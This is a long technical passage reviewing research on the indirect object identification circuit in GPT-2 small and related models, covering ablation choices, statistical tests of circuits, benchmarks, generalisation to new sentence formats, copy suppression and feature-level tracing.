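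On two Tracr models, none of the three algorithms recovered the known circuit perfectly. Miller and colleagues found that this circuit consisted of the edges the model needs under zero ablation, whereas the algorithms used or approximated resample ablation. Two of the algorithms also scored nodes rather than edges, and an edge between two important nodes can itself be unimportant. When Miller and colleagues replaced the known circuit with the edges needed under resample ablation and adapted those two algorithms to score edges, all three recovered the new circuit perfectly.

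The published IOI circuit is a less certain ground truth for testing circuit-finding algorithms than a compiled program. Wang and colleagues found it by replacing activations one path at a time, evaluated it with mean ablation, and treated MLPs as part of the connections between heads. An algorithm that uses another ablation, or treats MLPs as separate components, can return a different circuit without being wrong. A low score could therefore mean that the algorithm is poor, that it solved a slightly different problem, or that the published circuit has errors. Agreement with the published circuit is still some evidence in an algorithm's favour, since it is unlikely to happen by chance.

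### Other circuits

Miller and colleagues found similar sensitivity in two other published circuits. One belongs to a small attention-only transformer that completes the next variable name in the documentation of a Python function. The original test ablated nodes with resampled values. When Miller and colleagues ablated edges instead, the circuit did much better under mean ablation than under resample ablation. The circuit's description specifies token positions, which the original test ignored, and separating them lowered the circuit's score sharply. The circuit therefore seems to leave out work that the model does at other positions.

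The other circuit is part of a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model and recalls which of three sports a famous player plays. Mean ablation had given good results, but with resample ablation the proportion of right answers fell to zero. The replacement activations always came from a player of a different sport, so they pushed the model towards a wrong answer, whereas an average over players favours no particular sport. Miller's team notes that this doesn't refute the original finding, because the original researchers wanted to locate where the model recalls the fact and had not claimed to have the full circuit.

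### Causal scrubbing by one of the original team

Redwood Research developed a stricter test partly in response to the IOI project. *Causal Scrubbing* compares this method with the mean ablation that Wang and colleagues used. The researcher starts with a hypothesis about what each part of a network computes, then replaces activations with those from other inputs that should be equivalent if the hypothesis is right. For example, if a head supposedly detects only whether a number is even, the researcher can replace its activation on 4 with its activation on 8. The output should then stay the same, and any drop in performance measures what the hypothesis missed.

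The method also treats every path through the network separately. One later component can receive a head's original output while another receives a replacement, so a hypothesis has to specify which paths matter as well as which heads.

Alexandre Variengien, a co-author of the IOI paper, later applied causal scrubbing to its circuit. He used a simple version in which the paths in the circuit received the correct sentence and all other paths received a sentence from the same template with random names. This tests whether the circuit contains the right paths, but not whether each head has the role described in the paper.

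He left the MLPs unscrubbed on every path in the circuit because the paper had made no claims about them. He kept only the attention heads in the circuit, and distinguished each head's three inputs: the query and key, which determine where the head attends, and the value, which determines what it copies. The average logit difference was 1.85, or 50% of the full model's, compared with 87% in the original test.

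In a stricter experiment, he kept only the direct connections between the circuit's own heads, but let other heads and MLPs contribute to the inputs of certain parts of the circuit, mainly its early heads. The share fell to 22%.

Both figures varied widely between sentences, with standard deviations of 57 and 64 percentage points. With 100 sentences, a standard deviation of 57 points gives an uncertainty of about 6 points in the average, so the drop from 87% to 50% is not just noise. Variengien didn't know what caused the variation, but suspected that different names trigger different mechanisms in the model.

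He said the scores were lower because resampling does more damage than averaging on this task, and because causal scrubbing restricts paths, while the original test restricted only heads. For example, the original test let the Name Movers read the correct output of the Induction Heads directly, and his did not. He concluded that the circuit is probably one of the best small sets of paths for explaining the behaviour, but that many other paths matter and have no short description. After these results, he thought less of the explanation than he had based on the 87% score, but he did not doubt the paper's main claims.

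The edge ablations by Miller and colleagues complicate Variengien's second reason, because they also removed the connections that the circuit leaves out, and the score rose instead of falling. Variengien changed the replacement value and the treatment of paths at the same time, so his result can't show how much each contributed. His test also separates whole paths, while theirs separates only single connections. Both sets of results show that the node-based 87% did not reflect how the circuit behaves with only its own connections.

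### Testing the circuit against an ideal one

A score of 87% or 50% is hard to judge without a comparison. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, therefore turned the idea of a circuit into pass-or-fail statistical tests. They tested six circuits, two compiled with Tracr and four that researchers had found in trained transformers. Following Conmy and colleagues, they ablated edges and, for the IOI circuit, took replacement values from sentences with unrelated names.

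Three of the tests describe an ideal circuit:

- **Equivalence** asks whether the circuit does the task as well as the model. On a random input, each should be about equally likely to score higher, so the circuit should beat the model between 40% and 60% of the time.
- **Independence** asks whether the circuit contains everything relevant to the task. If it does, then once researchers ablate it, the score of what remains should have no statistical relationship with the score of the full model.
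- **Minimality** asks whether the circuit has any spare edges. The team added random paths to the circuit, removed one of the new edges, and recorded how much the score changed. An edge of the original circuit counts as spare if removing it doesn't clearly matter more than removing most of these random ones.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled Tracr programs | pass | pass | pass |
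| Induction (continuing a repeated sequence) | fail | pass | pass |
| Python documentation | fail | fail | pass |
| Greater-than (completing a range of years, in GPT-2 small) | fail | fail | fail |
| IOI | fail | fail | fail |

(The appendix of the paper contradicts the pass on minimality for the Python circuit, and describes less than half of its edges as significant.)

The IOI circuit came closest to passing the equivalence test. It beat the full model on 24% of inputs, compared with 3% to 10% for the other three circuits from trained models. This result also shows how much the ablation matters. When Miller and colleagues ablated edges separately at each token position, the median score was over 100%, so the circuit must have beaten the model on more than half of the sentences. Shi and colleagues used a different setup, and the circuit did worse than the model on about three-quarters of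 inputs.

A circuit can also pass the equivalence test without approximating the model closely. The test measures how often the circuit outperforms the model, not by how much, so a circuit that scores far above the model on half the inputs and far below it on the other half would pass. A circuit that always scores slightly below the model would fail, although it is the better approximation.

To test independence, Shi and colleagues measured the relationship between the two scores with a statistic called HSIC, which is zero when two quantities are unrelated. For the IOI circuit it was 0.001, with a p-value of 0.01, so some information relevant to the task survives outside the circuit. The test doesn't measure how much. The greater-than circuit failed with a value that rounds to 0.000, and the induction circuit passed with 0.001. A pass is weak evidence, because it means only that the test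 didn't detect a relationship, and the induction test used just 40 sequences. The team acknowledges that it didn't study how often its tests miss a real difference.

The minimality result is easier to interpret. The team removed edges from the IOI circuit one at a time, starting with the least important, and could remove about 20% with little effect on how well the circuit matched the model. For the greater-than circuit, the figure was around 50%. As they removed more edges from the IOI circuit, the match sometimes got better and sometimes worse, which they attribute to complications such as the Negative Name Movers. The presence of removable edges agrees with the original paper, where some heads passed the minimality test with tiny effects. It also means that a search algorithm would be scored lower for omitting these edges, even though the model doesn't need them.

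### Testing the circuit against random ones

Few parts of a trained network are likely to meet an ideal standard exactly, so Shi and colleagues also compared each circuit with random ones. They built each random circuit by adding random paths from input to output until it reached a chosen size. They scored every circuit by its error on each input, so that errors in opposite directions couldn't cancel.

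The IOI circuit matched the model significantly better than random circuits that contained 90% of all the model's edges. Even at that size, most random circuits lack some edge that the task needs. If the task needs 50 particular edges, for example, and a random circuit includes each with a probability of 0.9, it has about a 0.5% chance of including all 50. The result shows that the published circuit's edges are far from an arbitrary selection and that leaving out a few important ones makes the match much worse, but it doesn't show that the circuit is complete.

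They also compared the effects of removing circuits. Ablating the IOI circuit did more harm than ablating a random circuit of the same size, whether the random circuit was drawn from the rest of the model or from the whole model. But ablating the IOI circuit also took the model further from its normal behaviour than ablating the entire model. This effect disappeared with zero ablation.

One possible explanation is that replacing every activation with its value from a sentence about other people leaves the model with no preference between Mary and John, so the logit difference is about zero. When only the circuit is ablated, the other components still receive the original sentence and may favour "John", which would make the logit difference negative. Shi and colleagues conclude that the damage from removing a circuit is not enough to judge its quality, especially when the replacement values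 come from other sentences.

### How a shared benchmark scores IOI circuits

If scores depend on so many choices, researchers can compare circuits only after fixing those choices. *MIB* (2025), the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, fixes them for several tasks, including IOI. It uses 40,000 newly generated IOI sentences and takes replacement values from sentences with three unrelated names. The training set, the validation set and one of the two test sets are public. The other test set is private, so researchers have to upload their circuits for scoring and can't tune them to its sentences.

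For a circuit C in a network N, the benchmark defines faithfulness as

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

Here m is the logit difference, and m(∅) is its value when everything is ablated. Wang and colleagues did not subtract this baseline in their formula. Subtracting it gives an empty circuit a score of 0 and the full network a score of 1, whatever the value of m(∅).

The benchmark requires each circuit-finding method to supply circuits of many sizes, from a tiny fraction of the edges to all of them, and plots their faithfulness against size. It summarises the curve with two metrics. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve, and higher is better. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and a faithfulness of 1, and lower is better.

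CPR and CMD treat a circuit that outperforms the model in opposite ways. A faithfulness of 1.3 at some circuit size improves the CPR, which suits a researcher looking for the parts that help the model get the answer right. It worsens the CMD by as much as a faithfulness of 0.7 would, which suits a researcher who wants to reproduce the model's behavior, including its uncertainty. By the second standard, the published circuit's score of nearly 150% is a worse match to the model than the original 87%.

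The benchmark's fixed rules make scores comparable but don't make the chosen ablation the right one. The top-ranked method is the best at finding circuits that work when the replacement activations come from sentences with unrelated names, and it might rank lower with zero ablation.

The benchmark also includes a model trained to contain a known IOI circuit, so researchers can check directly whether a method finds the right edges. This circuit is a better reference than one found by experiment. But the compiled model that counts the letter "x" shows that the edges a network needs can change with the ablation, even when people know exactly how the network works.

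## Running the IOI circuit on other prompts and other networks

The ablation studies tested the IOI circuit on sentences much like those Wang and colleagues used to find it, and even there the circuit's match with the model varied from sentence to sentence. The circuit may not explain how GPT-2 small handles sentences of a different form. Other networks also complete IOI sentences correctly, but may do so differently.

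### The sentences on which circuit and model disagree most

To find the circuit's worst cases, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, compared the full output of the circuit with the full output of the model, not just the logits of two names. They used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

D = Σ M(w) · ln( M(w) / C(w) )

where M(w) and C(w) are the probabilities that the model and the circuit give to the next token w, and the sum runs over all tokens. It is 0 when the two outputs are identical. If the model is almost certain of one name, D is close to −ln of the probability that the circuit gives that name. A divergence of 0.59 then means that the circuit gives the name a probability of about 55%, and a divergence of 8.83 means about 1 in 7,000.

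Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso drew 1,000 IOI sentences and 1,000 replacement sentences with unrelated names, and ran the circuit on all one million combinations. Every edge outside the circuit took its value from the replacement sentence. In earlier tests, the replacement sentence had the same place and object as the original. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso allowed any place and object in their main experiment because the published explanation of the circuit doesn't depend on either, and they repeated the test with matching sentences. They did the same for the Python documentation and greater-than circuits.

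| Circuit | Matching replacement: mean | Matching replacement: largest | Any replacement: mean | Any replacement: largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 0.59 | 8.83 | 5.15 | 14.64 |
| Python documentation | 1.38 | 9.97 | 3.91 | 12.07 |
| Greater-than | 0.08 | 0.60 | 2.09 | 5.31 |

With matching sentences, the IOI circuit's worst case is 15 times its mean. The ten worst pairs listed all fail in the same way. The model correctly predicts the name that occurs once, while the circuit confidently predicts the repeated name, which it is supposed to suppress. In three of the ten, the replacement sentence happened to contain that wrong name, which random draws from a long list of names would rarely produce. Some of the worst cases may therefore come from an unlucky replacement rather than a gap in the circuit.

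The results for unrestricted replacements need more caution, because some of the divergences don't fit the outputs listed with them. For a sentence in which Kevin gives a necklace to Allison, the circuit's most likely next word is "Allison", yet the divergence is 13.50. The top-ranked of GPT-2's 50,257 tokens has a probability of at least 1 in 50,257, so the divergence should be at most about 11. The listed logits imply a far smaller one. At least two more of the ten worst pairs have the same problem.

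The failing sentences seem to share certain objects. The data contain only eight objects (ring, kiss, bone, basketball, computer, necklace, drink and snack), and eight of the ten worst matching pairs involve a kiss, a necklace or a ring. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso grouped all the pairs by object and found that "kiss" and "necklace" did especially badly in the highest percentiles. They suggest that parts of the model outside the circuit are dormant in ordinary contexts and become active in romantic ones. However, they didn't test this by intervening on those parts, and the other two of the ten worst matching pairs involve a basketball, as do four of the ten worst pairs in the unrestricted test.

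A search like this can't find the true worst case, since a rarer sentence might do worse. But it can put an upper bound on a high percentile. Let x_p be the true p-th percentile of the divergence, and take as an estimate the sample value at the slightly higher percentile p + ε. The estimate is too low only if at least (p + ε)n of the n sampled values fall below x_p, although each does so with probability p. The chance of avoiding this is

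Pr(estimate ≥ x_p) = Pr( Binomial(n, p) ≤ ⌈(p + ε)n⌉ − 1 )

1,049 independent samples are enough for 95% confidence that the sample's 99.5th percentile is at or above the true 99th percentile. The million pairs in the main experiment reuse the same 1,000 sentences, so they aren't independent. Cautiously counting them as 1,000 samples gives 93% confidence in the same bound.

### Sentences that repeat both names

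In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) changed the sentence format so that the published three-step procedure (drop any repeated name and output the one that is left) should fail. Their DoubleIO format adds a short remark such as "Mary was happy" before the final clause, so both names occur twice and neither is left. Their TripleIO format adds another remark about Mary, so a rule that suppresses the most repeated name would output "John".

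Wang and colleagues had tested the full model on sentences like the DoubleIO ones and found that it made more mistakes, but they had not run the circuit on them. Nainani and colleagues ran both the full model and the circuit on 200 sentences of each format.

| Format | Logit difference, full model | Logit difference, published circuit | Circuit divided by model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.48 | 3.12 | 0.90 |
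| DoubleIO | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.29 |
| TripleIO | 1.23 | 3.17 | 2.59 |

The full model still favours the right name in both new formats, though less strongly each time. Nainani and colleagues give its success on DoubleIO as about 89%, but this is a logit difference of 2.12 converted to a probability, so it isn't comparable with the 77% of sentences that the model got right in the original paper's version of this test.

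More surprisingly, the circuit does almost as well on the new formats as on the original one, and far better than the model. Nainani and colleagues traced this to the way researchers test circuits. They named the effect "S2 Hacking", after their label S2 for the second mention of the wrong name (the second "John"). In the original sentences, only that mention repeats an earlier name, so the published circuit includes paths from it to the heads that detect repetition, but none from other words. The test replaces the signal on every path outside the circuit with an average. On a DoubleIO sentence, the circuit therefore detects that "John" repeats but not that "Mary" does, so it suppresses "John" and outputs "Mary", as it would in any format where "John" is the wrong answer.

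Nainani and colleagues confirmed this by comparing where each head attends in the circuit and in the full model. The difference begins at head 3.0, which detects duplicates, and passes through Induction Heads 5.5 and 5.9 to S-Inhibition Head 8.6. In the full model, head 8.6 divides its attention about equally between the second "John" and the second "Mary", but in the circuit it gives "John" more than twice as much. Two other S-Inhibition Heads, 7.3 and 7.9, attend much more to "John" even in the full model. Nainani and colleagues suggest that these heads help the model get most of the new sentences right.

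Repeating the original path-patching search on the new formats, to find out how the full model handles them, turned up no new heads. All 26 heads of the published circuit were relevant again. The circuit needed only extra connections from the repeated mentions of "Mary" to the Duplicate Token and Previous Token Heads, which added 10 edges for DoubleIO and 20 for TripleIO to the original 110. With these edges, the circuit's logit difference falls to 1.62 on DoubleIO and 0.97 on TripleIO, slightly below the full model's instead of well above it.

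The extended circuits still leave out more than a fifth of the model's logit difference, so a complete overlap in heads doesn't mean that the explanation is complete. The original paper's list of heads holds up on sentences that Wang and colleagues didn't use to find it, but its three-step procedure doesn't, because the model usually gives the right answer where the procedure gives none.

The model must therefore have some way of choosing which repeated name to suppress, and word order seems to affect the choice. On DoubleIO sentences, the model's logit difference is 2.83 when the right name comes first and 1.20 when the wrong name does. Nainani and colleagues point to head 2.2, a Previous Token Head, which gives about twice as much attention to whichever name appears first. They left a full explanation to later work.

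### What counts as a correct answer

Wang and colleagues reported a 99.3% success rate for GPT-2 small on the original task. Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, reported 79.7% and described it as within the range of the original paper. The two studies measured success differently. Wang and colleagues counted a sentence as correct if the right name had a higher logit than the wrong one. Moghadasi and Ghaderi had the model continue the sentence with the most likely token at each step, and counted it as correct only if the first word of the continuation was exactly the right name. If the right name is "Mary" and the model gives "the" the highest logit, "Mary" the next highest and "John" a much lower one, the sentence counts as correct only by the first standard.

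The two standards can give very different results. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, measured both on seven newer models and three tasks, including IOI. In all 16 combinations of model and task they report, the model ranked the right answer above the alternative on at least 98.3% of prompts. The right answer was the single most likely next token on 54% to 100% of prompts in 15 of the combinations, and on 7% in the other. On GPT-2 small, He and colleagues used the same standard as Wang and colleagues and got 99.6%.

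The failures in the 2026 audit are also concentrated in prompts where the object is "the keys". The model failed on 42 of those 45 prompts (93.3%), but on only 19 of the 255 prompts with the other seven objects (7.5%). Moghadasi and Ghaderi describe the eight objects as taken from the original study, but only "drink" is also among the eight in the data that uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso used. The model may have continued many of the failed prompts with "the", since phrases like "the keys to the house" are common in English. The audit doesn't break down the wrong answers, so it can't rule this out. If this is the reason, the circuit that chooses between the two names could be working normally on these prompts.

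Moghadasi and Ghaderi audited the model to see whether its activations reveal why it fails. They passed the residual stream before layer 8 through a public sparse autoencoder with 24,576 features and compared the features on failed and successful prompts. The feature that differed most had an average activation of 10.28 on failures and 0.18 on successes, and its automatic label was "cryptographic keys". This suggested a simple explanation, that the model confuses door keys with encryption keys and loses track of the names.

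They then ran three checks, and the story passed none of them:

- Removing the feature from the residual stream should have restored the right answers. Instead, the number of correct answers on the 45 "keys" prompts fell from three to two.
- A classifier trained on the raw residual stream predicted failure as well as one trained on the 100 features that differed most, with an AUC of 0.929 against 0.927.
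- When they generated the prompts again with four other random seeds, a different feature came out on top each time, or at least one other than "cryptographic keys".

After the single-feature ablation, the model still failed on the "keys" prompts, at rates between 75% and 93% across the five sets. The effect of the phrase is therefore real, but the results do not support explaining it by one feature. Several features may cause the failures together, or the cause may lie in an earlier layer. For other studies of IOI, this means that the choice of objects can change the score by a large amount, at least under the strict standard.

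### How few heads can carry the answer

He and colleagues also measured how many attention heads carry the answer in GPT-2 small and in five copies that Stanford's Mistral project trained with one recipe and different random seeds. They applied the interchange intervention that Huang and colleagues used on neurons to a chosen set of heads at the last token. The test runs the network on a sentence whose answer is "Mary", but replaces the heads' outputs with those stored from a sentence whose answer is "John". The two sentences differ only in which of the two names repeats. The swap succeeds if "John" then gets a higher logit than "Mary".

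The success rate of a set of heads S is μ(S), the share of sentence pairs on which the swap works. The number that He and colleagues report is

M(τ) = the size of the smallest set S with μ(S) > τ

where τ is a threshold, normally 0.9. In words, it is the smallest number of heads that can redirect the network's answer more than 90% of the time. They picked the 14 heads with the largest individual effects in each network and tested all 16,384 subsets of them on 2,048 sentence pairs. To make sure that a smaller set wasn't hiding elsewhere, they also tested every single head and every pair among all 144.

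| Network | Best single head | Best pair | Best set of three | Heads needed at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.072 | 0.466 | 0.905 | 3 |
| Copy, seed 21 | 0.423 | 0.963 | 0.997 | 2 |
| Copy, seed 49 | 0.375 | 0.907 | 0.992 | 2 |
| Copy, seed 81 | 0.477 | 0.975 | 0.999 | 2 |
| Copy, seed 343 | 0.314 | 0.905 | 0.990 | 2 |
| Copy, seed 777 | 0.290 | 0.956 | 0.997 | 2 |

The three heads in GPT-2 small are 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10, all S-Inhibition Heads in the published circuit. This is consistent with a 26-head circuit, because the swap test changes only the signal about which name repeats and leaves the rest of the network running. By the last token, the Duplicate Token, Induction and Previous Token Heads have already run at earlier positions, and the stored outputs contain the result. The Name Movers still have to read the swapped signal and copy the name it points to. Wang and colleagues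 looked for the components needed to do the task when everything else is ablated, while He and colleagues asked how few heads are enough to change the answer.

The swap test supports the published circuit. He and colleagues chose their 14 heads by effect, without using the earlier results, and 11 of them belong to the circuit, including all four S-Inhibition Heads, two of the three Name Movers and five Backup Name Movers. The three heads that suffice on their own are S-Inhibition Heads, which, according to Wang and colleagues, turn the Name Movers' attention away from the repeated name.

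The exact counts are less certain than they look in the table. The best set of three heads in GPT-2 small clears the 0.9 threshold by half a percentage point. He and colleagues computed μ exactly for their 2,048 sentence pairs, but those pairs are a sample of IOI sentences, with a standard error of about 0.65 points, so new sentences could put the set below 0.9. The same is true of the best pairs of heads in two of the copies. He and colleagues also drew sentence pairs at random and stopped once the evidence was strong enough. Confirming that three heads suffice in GPT-2 small took a median of about 94,000 swaps, compared with about 400 to confirm that two suffice in the copy with seed 81. The usual practice of testing every candidate set on a fixed batch of prompts and reading off the best score is much less reliable. With batches of 100 prompts, it endorsed claims that were false by half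 a point 38% of the time.

GPT-2 small needs more heads than any of the copies at every threshold from 0.5 to 0.95, not just at 0.9, because its best pair of heads works on less than half of the sentences. This difference may not come from the random seed, since OpenAI used different training data and a different training recipe, and the copies also scale their attention scores differently. The copies differ from each other only in their seeds. They all need two heads at 0.9, but at 0.95 three of them need two heads and the other two need three.

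The number of heads needed to reach a success rate of 0.95 can change within one network while its behaviour stays nearly the same. He and colleagues followed the copy with seed 21 through the second half of its training. Its accuracy stayed between 98.5% and 99.2%, but the number of heads needed went from two to three and back because the best pair's success rate moved between 0.937 and 0.963. So a change from two heads to three can mean that one pair has fallen slightly below the threshold, and it doesn't prove that the network has reorganised.

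They also applied the swap test to instruction-tuned models of up to 7.6 billion parameters. They searched for good sets of heads instead of testing every set, which gives an upper limit on the number of heads needed but often not the exact number. For IOI at a threshold of 0.9, the smallest model (360 million parameters) needs exactly three heads, and the largest needs between two and seven.

### The same heads in a second task

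A circuit is more useful if the network uses it for more than one kind of sentence. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) compares IOI with Colored Objects, a task whose prompt lists three objects with their colours, such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and asks for the colour of one of them. Both tasks require the model to pick one of several words in the prompt and copy it, but the sentences have little else in common.

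GPT-2 small does badly on Colored Objects, so they worked with GPT-2 medium, which has 24 layers of 16 heads. They repeated the search for the IOI circuit and found all of its main parts in the larger model, then ran the same search on Colored Objects. Keeping the 2% most important heads at each stage, they found 32 distinct heads across the two circuits, 25 of which (78%) were in both. The circuits shared most of the heads that detect repetition and most of the heads that copy the answer.

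The main difference was in the step between them. In IOI, the inhibition heads signal which name to avoid. In Colored Objects, three other heads, which Merullo and colleagues call content gatherers, collect information from the question about which object it refers to, and this directs the copying heads' attention. When Merullo and colleagues stopped these three heads from attending to the question, accuracy fell from 49.6% to 35%, about chance for three colours. Doing the same to three random heads from the same layers left accuracy at 49.9%.

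On this task, the model always answered with one of the three colours in the question but was right only about half the time. The inhibition heads were active but spread their signal over all the colours, including the correct one. Merullo and colleagues adjusted four heads so that this part of the network behaved more as it does in IOI, and accuracy rose to 93.7%. The copying heads also responded as the IOI circuit predicts. The researchers call the interventions "ideal" and a proof of concept, so the result is evidence of how the heads work together, not a practical way to improve the model.

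This is a stronger test than counting shared heads, because an overlap figure depends on the threshold for importance, and Merullo and colleagues acknowledge that they have no exact way to measure it. They also note that the greater-than circuit in GPT-2 small shares essentially no heads or specific behaviours with the IOI circuit, so not every pair of tasks has an overlap as high as 78%.

### Other sizes and other stages of training

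GPT-2 small and GPT-2 medium come from the same family, so they could share traits that other models lack. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, studied the Pythia models, whose developers published 154 snapshots of each model taken during training. They searched for IOI circuits in the snapshots of models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. For larger models, up to 12 billion parameters, they tested only the behaviour.

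Tigges and colleagues estimated the importance of each edge from gradients, because a full path-patching search on so many snapshots would have taken too long. They then looked for the smallest set of edges that kept at least 80% of the model's performance. Almost all the models ended up about equally good at the task, and larger models didn't consistently learn it faster. Models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters learned it soonest, while those with 6.9 and 12 billion learned it at about the same pace as the one with 160 million. At every size, heads that behave like Name Movers appeared after about 2 to 8 billion tokens of training, as the model began to solve the task or just before.

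A head that acted as a Name Mover at one stage of training could do so more weakly later, or not at all, while the model's performance held steady because other heads took over. Tigges and colleagues conclude that the algorithm is stable even though the heads that carry it out change, and that it is similar across model sizes, although larger models use larger circuits. The division of labour between classes of heads is therefore the most general part of the original GPT-2 small result, and the list of 26 numbered heads is the least general.

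The evidence for a shared algorithm is less direct than in GPT-2 small. Tigges and colleagues scored heads by how closely they matched head types from earlier research, and used path patching to check that these types matter in Pythia. This method can confirm that a known type is present, but it could miss a mechanism that nobody has described. Their IOI dataset also had only 70 sentences, though they report that larger datasets did not give significantly better results.

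Negative heads, however, behave differently from network to network. In GPT-2 small, the Negative Name Movers lower the score of the right name. In GPT-2 medium, Merullo and colleagues found one active negative head, 19.1, which attends only to the second mention of the wrong name and lowers that name's score. By their measure, it contributes more to the logit difference than any other head. Tigges and colleagues found that such heads also help the model choose the right name in Pythia. Both names already have high scores by the time these heads act, and the heads lower the score of the name that occurs most often.

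## Looking inside the IOI circuit's attention heads

Wang and colleagues named the circuit's heads after what they do in one kind of sentence. Later researchers revised several of these descriptions after studying the same heads on other text or breaking down their outputs. Negative heads lower the right name's score in GPT-2 small but the wrong name's score in Pythia, which suggests that their function is not to suppress the right answer.

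### Why a head would lower the right answer

McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, studied head 10.7, one of the two Negative Name Movers, on OpenWebText, an open replica of GPT-2's training data. They concluded that its main job on ordinary text is to correct careless copying, in three steps:

1. Earlier layers predict that the next word is one that has already appeared. After "All's fair in love and", they predict "love".
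2. The head attends back to the earlier "love".
3. The head lowers the score of "love", which leaves more probability for "war".

In an IOI sentence, the Name Movers in layer 9 raise the score of "Mary" before head 10.7 runs. Because "Mary" is now predicted and has already appeared in the sentence, the head attends to it and lowers its score, though not by enough to change the answer. The head does the same thing in the proverb, but here the copied word is correct.

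McDougall and colleagues studied the head on real text by sampling from the 5% of predictions it affected most, which account for half of its contribution to reducing the model's error. The head followed the three steps in 80% of the sampled cases.

They also calculated from the weights how the head treats each token in the vocabulary. For 84.7% of tokens, when the head attends to the token, that token is among the ten whose scores it lowers most. For 95.7% of tokens, the head attends most to the token when earlier layers predict it. GPT-2 uses the same vectors to read tokens in and to predict them, so the attention result could have meant only that the head looks for copies of the current word. The match was much weaker when they used the current word in place of the predicted one, which counts against that explanation.

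They then measured how much of the head's effect the three steps explain. They kept only the head's output from the 5% of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly, and only the part of that output that lowers the score of the token it came from. The measure is

effect explained = 1 − D(copy suppression only) / D(head ablated)

where each D is the average KL divergence from the model's normal output, and "ablated" means that the head's direct contribution takes its average value. The result was 76.9%. Restricting only the tokens that the head reads from gave 95.2%, and restricting only what it writes gave 81.1%, so most of the unexplained part is in what the head writes.

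The test keeps the head's real attention weights on the tokens it retains, so the 76.9% shows that the head mostly suppresses copies, but McDougall and colleagues acknowledge that they can't say exactly when or how strongly it will do so. They also don't know why training produces such heads. One of their theories is that the heads curb overconfidence, since removing the direct effect of head 10.7 makes the slightly overconfident model underconfident.

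The same search in GPT-2 medium picked out two of the three heads most negative on IOI. McDougall and colleagues also found copy suppression, though weaker, in the Pythia models. If Pythia's negative heads work this way, they should lower whichever name the earlier layers favour, which would explain why Tigges and colleagues found them lowering the wrong one.

### What happens when the Name Movers are out

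Copy suppression also partly explains why ablating all three Name Movers lowered the logit difference by only 5% in the original paper. Wang and colleagues attributed this compensation, known as self-repair, to the Backup Name Movers. But negative heads can also compensate by suppressing the answer less, without writing in its favour.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the Name Movers add 3 to the logit difference, the negative heads subtract 2, and everything else adds 2.5, for a total of 3.5. If the other contributions stayed the same, removing the Name Movers would leave 0.5. But the negative heads now have much less copying to suppress. If they subtract only 0.5, the total is 2, so the logit difference falls by 1.5, half the expected drop of 3.

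McDougall and colleagues measured this by comparing each later head's contribution to the logit difference before and after the ablation. A head's share of the repair is its own change divided by the sum of the changes:

share of head c = (after_c − before_c) / Σ(after_i − before_i)

The two negative heads together account for 39% of the repair, and backup heads are the main contributors to the rest. When the Name Movers copy a name, negative heads attend to it more and lower its score. Backup heads raise the score of a name they attend to, but they attend to it less when the Name Movers copy it. Ablating the Name Movers therefore weakens the negative heads and strengthens the backup heads, and both changes raise the score of "Mary".

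Nobody has fully explained what activates the backup heads. The Name Movers write along the direction in the residual stream that raises the score of "Mary", so that direction is an obvious candidate. When the team removed it from the Name Movers' signal to the later heads, most backup heads barely changed, and even the negative heads depended on it only in part.

Wang and colleagues guessed that dropout causes this redundancy. Pythia was trained without dropout and still has copy suppression, so this form of self-repair doesn't need dropout, though dropout may still explain the backup heads. The results also give another reason to distrust ablation as a measure of importance, since even a negative head has a substitute. When head 10.7 is ablated, the copied word keeps its high score until the other negative head, 11.10, suppresses it.

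### Taking the heads' outputs apart

A head's output is a vector of 768 numbers that can carry several signals at once, and sparse autoencoders are one way to separate them. In *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs*, Ge, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained autoencoders on the outputs of GPT-2 small's attention layers and replaced its MLPs with transcoders. With these replacements and fixed attention weights, each feature contributes to later features by a fixed multiple of its activation, and the contributions add up exactly. The team could therefore trace the model's answer back to earlier features without ablating anything, which would have activated the backup heads.

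They traced the sentence about Mary and John and a version with the first two names swapped. The features fell into groups that match four of the published head classes.

| Class | Heads in the published circuit | Heads that Ge and colleagues matched to features |
|---|---|---|
| Name Mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | 9.6, 9.9 |
| S-Inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | 7.3, 7.6, 8.10 |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | 5.5, 6.9 |
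| Previous Token | 2.2, 4.11 | 2.2, 3.2, 4.1 |

Ge and colleagues describe the agreement as strong, which is fair for the roles, since the same kinds of heads appear in the same order. But only seven of their ten heads are on the published list, though head 4.1 could be a misprint for 4.11. Their list also has no counterpart to the Duplicate Token Heads.

These heads use different features for the two name orders. When the sentence begins "When John and Mary", the token "Mary" activates a feature for a name that follows "and". The second "John" activates an induction feature that predicts "and", because "and" followed the first "John". The final "to" receives this signal and attends to the name after "and", and the Name Movers copy "Mary".

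In a sentence that begins "When Mary and John", the right answer comes before "and", so searching for a name after "and" would give the wrong one. Instead, "Mary" activates a feature that GPT-4 labelled as the likely main topic of the text. The repeated "John" suppresses the search, and the final "to" retrieves the main topic, Mary.

This would help explain why the published circuit scores differently on the two name orders, and why the position signal matters more than the name signal. But Ge and colleagues call their reading "non-rigorous" and warn that it might not hold for other inputs. They based it on one sentence and a variant of it and, at least for the topic feature, on a GPT-4 label. Their tracing also leaves out whatever the autoencoders failed to reconstruct, even though that part contributes to the model's performance.

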